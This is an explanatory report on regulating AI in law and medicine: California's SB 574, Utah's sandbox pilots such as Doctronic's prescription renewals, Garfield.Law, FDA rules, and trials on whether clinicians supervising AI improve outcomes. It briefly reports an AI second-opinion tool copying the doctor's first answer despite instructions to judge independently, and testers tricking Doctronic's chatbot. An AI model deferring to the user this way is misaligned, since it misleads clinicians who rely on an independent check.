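Lawyers' malpractice policies commonly cover damages for negligent work but exclude fines and sanctions. A firm sanctioned like those in *Lacey* might therefore be insured against a claim by the client, but would probably have to pay the $31,100 itself. The broad AI exclusion that the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted for professional-errors policies would leave a law firm far more exposed, because even an ordinary claim over negligent research might not be covered if the firm had used AI in the work.

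### The new rules of 2026

California's SB 574 regulates lawyers' use of AI. It passed both houses unanimously, and Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It should take effect in January 2027. Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom’s Desk*, posted on the state senate's website, calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. Lawyers who use it for assistance must keep confidential information out of systems that don't restrict access to it, take reasonable steps to verify the output, and correct any errors. They must also tell the court about AI use in every document they submit. The act sets no minimum amount of use for disclosure, so a lawyer who had AI shorten one paragraph would apparently have to disclose it.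 If nearly every filing carries the same notice, judges will learn little from it.

Lawyers already owed most of these duties under ethics rules, and Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* discusses this objection. The ban on delegation is newer and vaguer. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) asks what "delegate" means in a profession that AI is already changing. If a tool drafts a whole contract and a lawyer reads and approves it, the lawyer has probably used AI only to "assist", which the act allows. The act does not define how little review would turn assistance into delegation.

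SB 574 also bans any court filing with a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" has not personally verified. An earlier version required "the attorney" responsible to have both read and personally verified the citation, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. The final wording seems to let a partner rely on an associate who shares responsibility for the filing.

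This ban has two large gaps. The section of California's procedure code that contains it does not apply to discovery motions, which are disputes over access to evidence, and the filings in both *Lacey* and *Johnson* were of that kind. The section also gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing before a court can punish them under it. The State Bar could still act on the separate duty to verify AI output, which has neither limit. Where the section does apply, firms share responsibility for their lawyers' violations except in "exceptional circumstances", so a firm like Butler Snow would have to argue that having a good AI policy counts as such a circumstance.

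Florida's court rules now require anyone filing to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports, but don't require extra disclosure from AI users. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI and decided against it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm as a punishment. It also fined the firm's lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

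### Does checking cancel the savings?

Lawyers complain that these duties leave AI with little value. PointOne, a software vendor, says in its newsletter *AI Hallucinations in Legal Docs Surge* that the only way to spot a fake case is to verify every citation by hand, which "eliminates the time-saving benefit of using AI". The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this the "verification-value paradox" and argues that the net benefit of AI to lawyers will often be negligible.

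Whether it is negligible depends on the task. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to open each case and confirm that it supports the point, checking a brief with 27 citations, as in *Lacey*, takes four and a half hours. If generating the draft takes half an hour and revising it takes an hour, the brief takes six hours. That saves four hours for a lawyer who would have needed ten without AI, but adds an hour for a specialist who would have needed five.

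Lawyers had to read the cases they cited long before AI, which weakens the complaint. Someone who writes a brief by hand does much of that reading while choosing the cases, so a fair comparison counts reading time both with and without AI. If the specialist's five hours leave no time to confirm that familiar cases are still good law, the specialist is saving time by skipping a duty. Opinion 512 also allows lighter checks for work such as contract summaries once a lawyer has tested the tool. A lawyer who asks AI only for a list of possible arguments has no citations to check until they choose which arguments to use.

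Software can do part of the checking. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that matches citations against more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Commercial services flag cases that later courts have overturned. A lawyer still has to read a case to see whether it supports the argument. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case will notice those mistakes, and that review will take time even if citation software improves.

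How a firm charges affects whether its lawyers check AI drafts. Lawyers who bill by the hour are paid for checking. At a flat fee of $2,000, the six-hour brief earns a lawyer about $333 an hour, or about $1,333 an hour if the lawyer skips the four and a half hours of checks. The median recorded payment of $3,000, which a lawyer risks only if somebody notices the error, may not outweigh that gain across dozens of briefs. Partners who set fees and deadlines can change this by paying for checking time, which is more useful supervision than repeating warnings about ChatGPT.

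## Can an AI service be authorised to practise in its own right?

Lawyers at a firm that drafts with AI must still check the work, but some regulators have begun to let companies do reserved work with much less checking, on conditions agreed in advance. Utah lets a chatbot renew prescriptions, and England has authorised a law firm that delivers its services through AI. Both keep a licensed person answerable for the output instead of licensing the software itself, though in Utah that person may eventually see only a small sample of the output.

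### Doctronic's agreement with Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together suspend a state rule for one company for a limited period and study the results, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox's best-known participant is Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026.

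The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows Doctronic's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. It may renew about 190 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but not controlled substances or injections.

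A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a Utah-licensed clinician takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. It then applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It must refer complex or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

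Doctors' oversight decreases in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review between 5 and 10 per cent of renewals each month. The state has since made the first stage longer. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions, so a good record with statins no longer counts towards blood thinners. The office must also approve the move to the second stage.

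### The first results

Doctronic's doctors reviewed the first five months of renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate on the information the AI had gathered.

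At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would have neither doctor's support. In the third stage, a 10 per cent sample would catch about two of those 22, after the patients had received the drugs. The patients in the other 20 cases would not necessarily be harmed, since the first doctors had asked for more information rather than found an error. But the state could not tell from agreement rates how many would be harmed.

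The doctors also judged 31 per cent of the AI's clinical escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients an unnecessary appointment, but it could also lead to more approvals that neither doctor would support. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

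One benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is how often doctors agree with its AI, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with its next prescribing company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98 per cent of its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctronic's early figures would not have met the 98 per cent requirement, even with the second doctor's opinion counted in its favour.

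About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found that the system was vulnerable to users who deliberately tried to trick it, and the office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage, and the office had started an independent review. The initial term ended in October 2026, and according to the office's published answers, any continuation would require a new decision.

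### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the programme only after patients could use it. The signatories argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, because a dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one.

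The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That answers an objection to the first stage, but the board was also worried about what comes after it. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, which now comments on new proposals.

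The board described how refills should work, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that in many practices a covering doctor approves a queue of requests with little individual review. It adds that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The memorandum also concedes a weakness in this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, because kidney function or blood pressure can change between refills. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether a recent blood test shows that one of them is now dangerous for the patient.

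The office considered requiring those records, or a free video appointment, before any renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, and note the reason if they decline. The stricter rule would have excluded some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office proposed tighter conditions for riskier drugs. A patient on the blood thinner apixaban, for example, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that board members had criticised.

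### Who would pay an injured patient?

Utah's agreement with Doctronic suspends enforcement by the licensing division and leaves patients' legal remedies intact. Yet the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A patient left with a $400,000 hospital bill after Doctronic wrongly renewed a blood thinner would have had to persuade a court to disregard both clauses. In the May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, reasoning that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

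Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the office describes as responsible for the tool's work and still subject to ordinary licensing standards. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to pursue a doctor for unprofessional conduct if the doctor, as the named prescriber, merely relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The patient can still sue that doctor.

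A suit might also be hard to win. In the third stage, the named doctor will never have seen most renewals, so the patient would have to show that the doctor was careless in approving the system's rules, or that Doctronic was negligent. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a signing doctor, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

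The office's published answers require participants to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Doctronic's original agreement lacks this requirement and imposes only a general duty to have adequate financial resources, though the company says it has bought a malpractice policy for its AI. Self-insurance is the weak point in the rule because the answers set no minimum sum. A start-up with $2 million in the bank could insure itself and be unable to pay a $3 million award.

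### The rest of the sandbox

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah has added three pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription.

| Company | What the agreement allows | Main limits |
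|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | A mental-health app that schools offer to teenagers | Must pass severe cases to trusted adults |
| Dentacor | Dental hygienists using AI to make certain diagnoses without a dentist | Specific dental conditions |
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | No antipsychotics or benzodiazepines; suicidal patients go to a clinician |
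| August AI | Routine prescription renewals | No controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosis of acne and first prescriptions for it | Adults only; creams and gels only; no severe acne |
| Expect Fitness | Exercise and care plans for pelvic floor therapy | Adult women; conservative treatment only |

ElizaChat's agreement gives it a milder form of relief. According to TechBuzz News (2024), the company gets 30 days to correct the problem if its app holds conversations reserved for licensed therapists. The state's chatbot statute, by contrast, applies to every company that offers such a product.

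Nolla's AI can choose only from treatments that clinicians have approved in advance, based on facial photographs and a structured questionnaire. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews the day's decisions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). After that, doctors check a weekly sample. In the office's general account of such pilots, two independent doctors, rather than one, must approve each prescription in the first stage. A serious adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and returns every case to human review.

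Acne cream is a sensible choice for testing AI on first prescriptions, because a mistake is usually mild and reversible. For the same reason, a good result with acne would be weak evidence that AI could safely start someone on a heart drug.

Texas, Arizona and Delaware have created sandboxes too, according to Hooper Lundy. A federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

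### Garfield.Law

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised an AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, without a waiver, and announced the approval in May 2025. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its AI writes to the debtor (a first reminder letter costs £2), prepares the claim and guides the client through the procedure up to trial.

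The SRA required the firm to show how it would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The AI may not suggest case law, which removes the risk of the invented precedents that have caught out many lawyers. It needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the AI produces.

Philip Young, the litigator who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and then move to sampling. The £2 fee makes sampling almost unavoidable, because a solicitor whose time costs £120 an hour would use up the whole fee in one minute of reading. The SRA's announcement gave no error rates or agreement rates, so outsiders know less about Garfield's accuracy than about Doctronic's.

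An injured client is in a much better position, however. The client has a contract with a regulated firm, so they don't need to find a careless individual behind the AI. Solicitors' firms that trade as companies must carry insurance of at least £3 million for each claim. Small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman free of charge. The people Garfield writes to have none of this protection because they are not the firm's clients. Someone who receives a mistaken demand for £3,000 will mostly have to defend the claim in court.

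### Law firms that non-lawyers own

Most American states ban non-lawyers from owning law firms, which would make Garfield's model difficult there. Arizona dropped its ban in 2021. Its supreme court now licenses "alternative business structures", which may have non-lawyer owners as long as a compliance lawyer oversees the firm's conduct. More than 100 had licences by 2025, including Eudia Counsel, a firm built around its parent company's AI.

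The licence covers ownership and fee sharing, so a technology company can employ lawyers and profit from their work. It does not allow software to practise law, so the firm's lawyers still owe clients the duties in the ABA's opinion on AI. Clients can complain about the licensed firm, and Arizona can discipline it as well as its lawyers. But Arizona, like most states, does not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance.

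Utah's supreme court opened a separate sandbox for legal services in 2020. One of its original categories was for software providers with no lawyer involved, which came closer to authorising software in its own right. The court treated this as a higher-risk model and required companies to report on their services and any complaints. The published reports recorded few complaints of harm relative to the number of services, though clients who receive bad legal advice often don't realise it. The court later tightened the entry rules, and only about a dozen participants remained in 2025.

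### What FDA clearance settles

In medicine, a company may also need permission from the FDA, which decides whether it can sell a device for a stated purpose. Most devices reach the market through clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of lower-risk device can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

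The FDA has authorised software that makes a diagnosis by itself. In 2018 it allowed a system now called LumineticsCore to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs without a specialist reading them. In a trial of 900 patients at primary care clinics, the system detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease. Its maker has accepted liability for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, although the FDA required neither. This is close to what the American Medical Association has recommended for autonomous AI since 2019.

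A clinic can infer from FDA authorisation that a device worked well enough for its stated use, but states decide who may treat patients with it, because they regulate the practice of medicine. In 2024, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app that treats depression in adults who are also taking an antidepressant under a clinician's care. If its maker added a chatbot that held therapy sessions, the clearance would not make the chatbot a licensed therapist in Illinois. Colorado's exemption for FDA-regulated products excludes those that treat mental health disorders.

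Clearance also does not usually protect the maker from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. In an earlier case, it had let such claims go ahead against a device that had only been cleared, reasoning that a device can be equivalent to an older product without having been proven safe. A patient injured by a cleared app can therefore generally still sue over its design.

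Generative AI for mental health has progressed less. When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed it in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such device. The committee, whose advice doesn't bind the agency, considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot to treat adults with depression, then versions that would be sold without a prescription or would treat children. Its members raised concerns about suicidal users and about how to monitor a product whose answers vary.

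The FDA's next steps were more permissive. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected makers supply digital devices to certain Medicare patients before authorisation while collecting data. Depression and anxiety are among the eligible conditions. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises clinicians. Neither change means the FDA has found that a generative chatbot can treat depression safely.

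Utah's prescribing pilots raise a similar question about federal law. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of doctors' liability, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's jurisdiction. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That gives the companies some reassurance, but a later administration could decide to intervene.

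### Proposals to license AI

Under federal law, prescriptions must come from a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer the drug. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

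Requiring both permissions makes sense, because the FDA can judge a product and a state can decide what work to entrust to it. But the bill does not address malpractice. If an AI practitioner prescribed the wrong drug, there might be no human prescriber for the patient to sue, and the bill would not require the company to accept the liability a prescriber would have had or to buy insurance.

Other proposals would borrow more from how states license clinicians. Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that AI should be licensed. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, had already raised the same idea with colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Bressman says of Utah's pilot in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that "we have crossed a threshold" by in effect giving a medical licence to something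 that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of training and testing.

Licensing could follow much the same path as a young doctor's career. A system would pass an examination, treat patients under close supervision, and then practise within a defined scope. Its licence would need periodic renewal and could be suspended. Utah's stages already resemble the supervised part. The examination would have to involve real patients, because the chatbots in the Oxford study did far worse with ordinary users than with written cases.

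Licensing designed for human practitioners doesn't suit some features of software. A doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination, but a developer can replace a model overnight. A licence would therefore have to apply to one version, with new tests for any change that could affect care. A doctor with a mistaken belief about one drug may harm a few patients a year, but a model with the same fault could repeat the mistake with thousands in a week, so a regulator would need the power to suspend it within hours.

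Suspending an AI program's licence would not deter the program, because it has no career to lose. A licence would have to put pressure on the company through its revenue, insurance premiums and managers. This is largely what California's attorney general meant in 1982 by tying medical licences to personal responsibility. England deals with the problem more simply in Garfield's case, by licensing the firm and holding named people to account.

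### Authorisation and prohibition compared

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that a sandbox deals with liability by defining in advance who is responsible, while a ban avoids the question. One test of this claim is whether an injured person has an identifiable defendant with insurance.

| Arrangement | Identifiable defendant | Insurance the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's health pilots | The company and a named doctor | Malpractice cover for AI, or self-insurance |
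| Garfield.Law | The firm, with named solicitors accountable to the SRA | At least £3 million for each claim |
| FDA-authorised device | The manufacturer | None |
| State ban on AI therapy | Whoever ran the unlawful service, if the user can find them | None |

Authorisation does better than a ban at getting compensation to people who are harmed. Someone harmed by an unlawful therapy app in Illinois may be suing a start-up with no assets, and its insurer may refuse to cover claims over a service the company had no right to offer. A user who turned to a general chatbot instead can at least identify a wealthy developer, but courts haven't settled what duty that developer owes. The ban does help clients who move to a human therapist, because most therapists carry malpractice insurance.

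A ban may also prevent the injury, which this measure ignores. Being able to sue an insured defendant is little comfort to the family of someone who has died. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that Utah's approach makes human review occasional instead of continuous. Whether that makes patients less safe depends on how many errors the reviewers would have caught, which experiments on supervision have examined.

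Utah could strengthen its rules by copying two of England's insurance requirements. The first is a minimum amount of cover for each claim, in place of open-ended self-insurance. The second is that when a law firm closes without a successor, its insurer must keep covering claims about its past work for six years. American malpractice policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a patient whose injury is discovered a year after an AI start-up fails could have a valid claim but nobody to pay it.

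## Does requiring a professional to supervise AI make it safer?

Bans on AI therapy and schemes that authorise AI services both rely on licensed professionals to supervise the software. The trial evidence for this requirement is weaker than lawmakers assume. Clinicians who use AI usually do better than clinicians without it, but that doesn't prove they do better than the AI alone. When the AI is accurate, a reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct.

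### Five forms of supervision

The rules use "supervision" for arrangements that work at different times and prevent different errors.

| Form | Example | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | An Illinois therapist approves a treatment plan that AI drafted | Any error that the reviewer notices |
| Live presence | A Colorado therapist takes part while AI talks to a client | Any error that the therapist can interrupt or correct at once |
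| Later sampling | Doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of Doctronic's renewals in its final stage | Repeats of an error, after it has reached the first patients |
| Escalation | Doctronic's chatbot refers complex cases to a doctor | Errors in cases that the software recognises as difficult |
| A named responsible person | Solicitors answer for everything that Garfield.Law's AI produces | Nothing directly, but someone has a reason to insist on a safe system |

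No trial appears to have compared all five. Most of the evidence concerns clinicians who see the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

### Approval before use

Google has run the closest test of a doctor approving an AI's work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of Google's medical AI that interviews patients by text but may not give them a diagnosis or advice. The AI writes up the case, proposes a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor reads the transcript and edits the notes, then either sends the message or asks to see the patient.

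Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison with the AI, a group of less experienced doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. The supervising doctors didn't know who had written each set of notes. The AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7 per cent of scenarios, compared with 53.3 per cent for the less experienced doctors and 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

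The supervisors' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They improved the less experienced doctors' diagnoses more often, in 12 scenarios.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably underestimates clinicians. The supervisors used unfamiliar software and couldn't question a patient without ordering another consultation. But a doctor who approves an AI's work from its notes, as several laws allow, is in much the same position. The study also found that supervising the AI took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in earlier research.

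AI drafting may not even save professionals time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small pilot in which three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work, but reviewing took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

### When review adds errors

Even a competent reviewer can make matters worse by introducing more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 per cent of the errors but spoils 2 per cent of the sound recommendations. The reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors and creates 19 new ones, so review reduces the total only from 50 to 39.

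If a better AI gets 1 per cent of 1,000 cases wrong, the same reviewer fixes 6 of the 10 errors but introduces about 20 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to about 24.

| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 3.2% | 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound outputs the reviewer spoils. Review removes *c* × *e* and adds *f* × (1 − *e*), so it reduces the number of errors only if

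*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With the figures above, the break-even point is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2 per cent.

The reviewer's mistaken changes matter so much because most of the recommendations are sound. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of errors instead of 60, the break-even point would fall only to 2.4 per cent. If the reviewer still caught 60 per cent but spoiled half as many sound recommendations, it would fall to 1.6 per cent. A clinic could therefore gain more by asking a second clinician to confirm each change than by urging the reviewer to look harder, if the second clinician doesn't block too many good corrections.

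The calculation's biggest weakness is that it counts every error equally. A reviewing doctor might stop a fatal overdose but sometimes order an unnecessary blood test. If each error the reviewer fixes would have done ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer creates, the review would be well worth having at an AI error rate of 1 per cent, because the six corrections would prevent three times as much harm as the 20 new errors caused.

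The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed. A reviewer with one error in every 100 cases will probably catch a smaller share of errors than a reviewer with five, because long runs of correct answers encourage people to stop looking. The formula leaves out the cost of review and any improvement a developer makes by studying the corrections. It is still useful because it shows that a rule that helped with one model may not help with its successor.

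### Working with the AI during the case

None of these trials had a therapist sit in while AI talked to a client, so they don't directly test Colorado's live-presence rule. The closest evidence comes from doctors who conducted consultations themselves while AI advised them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, found that doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 per cent of consultations without AI and 74.6 per cent with it, after statistical adjustment.

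*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the trial people most often cite on this subject, gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors using GPT-4 may have scored lower than GPT-4 alone because they prompted it poorly or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

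Its result is now mainly of historical interest. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* summarises a later trial of treatment decisions by 92 doctors. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) then tried to fix how doctors and AI worked together. They designed a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's and pointed out where the two differed. The 70 doctors in the trial scored 75 per cent with ordinary resources, 82 per cent when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85 per cent when they could use it from the start. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it.

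Advice to "think first, then look at the AI" therefore has less support than one might expect. Doctors who used the AI from the start did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI gave a second opinion, it also seemed to copy the doctor's first answer, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. An AI second opinion may therefore be less independent than it looks.

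*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (November 2026) studied nine primary care doctors, who wrote a plan for each case and revised it after reading the AI's recommendations. On specialist cases, their adherence to evidence-based recommendations rose from 30.2 to 60.4 per cent, and very few of their changes made a plan worse. One doctor rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. Lawmakers hope supervisors will do this, but nine doctors are far too few to show how often it happens.

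Trials also tend to test older models. The journal version of Everett's trial appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4, and a large trial in Kenya, published in June, used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Microsoft's October study used a stronger system but didn't test doctors working with it. There is therefore little evidence on how well doctors supervise the best current models. The break-even calculation suggests that doctors' corrections will help less as models make fewer errors.

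### Clinicians who ignore good advice

The Kenyan trial was one of two large studies at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. A tool called AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during each visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must open a red alert but may ignore its advice. This reverses the usual legal arrangement, in which a professional checks the software, but the clinician still decides which of the AI's recommendations to accept.

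*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

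Those results required more than a good model. At first, clinicians left red alerts unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, and the rate was almost the same whether or not they could see the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues, the rate in the AI group fell to 20 per cent.

Fewer errors in the notes may not make patients healthier. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured AI, but that could be due to chance. The trial could have missed a modest benefit because treatment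 failed for so few patients in either group.

A panel of Kenyan doctors also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It judged only 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were clinically justified in only 284 cases.

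At least 634 of those 716 unjustified decisions must have been responses to good advice, because the panel rated all but 82 of the alerts as safe and appropriate. The right to disregard AI protected few patients here, because clinicians mostly used it against advice they should have followed.

Experienced specialists also give AI output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them by one standard measure, but the radiologists gave its output too little weight, and their performance did not improve on average when they had its help.

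### Clinicians who follow bad advice

Automation bias is the opposite mistake, accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

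The researchers had invented the suggestions and made them wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than a real product would have. Radiologists who encounter an error every few weeks may behave differently, but the experiment does show that expertise alone is weak protection against wrong suggestions.

An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment covered by the same review, ten British breast-screening readers examined cancers that an AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Requiring a clinician to approve each warning would not help in these cases, because the AI gives no warning.

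Training doesn't reliably stop professionals from following AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, and half received versions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. After adjustment, the errors reduced diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger fall.

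Harm is less frequent when the AI's error rate is more realistic. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of lung pathology software in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists went wrong by adopting the AI's error in 12 of those 120, which is 10 per cent of the AI's mistakes and 0.2 per cent of all observations. Overall, more observations improved than worsened.

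*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is less encouraging. Pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 560 assessments, the AI led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and abandon a right one 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from abandoning right judgements larger, but not more frequent.

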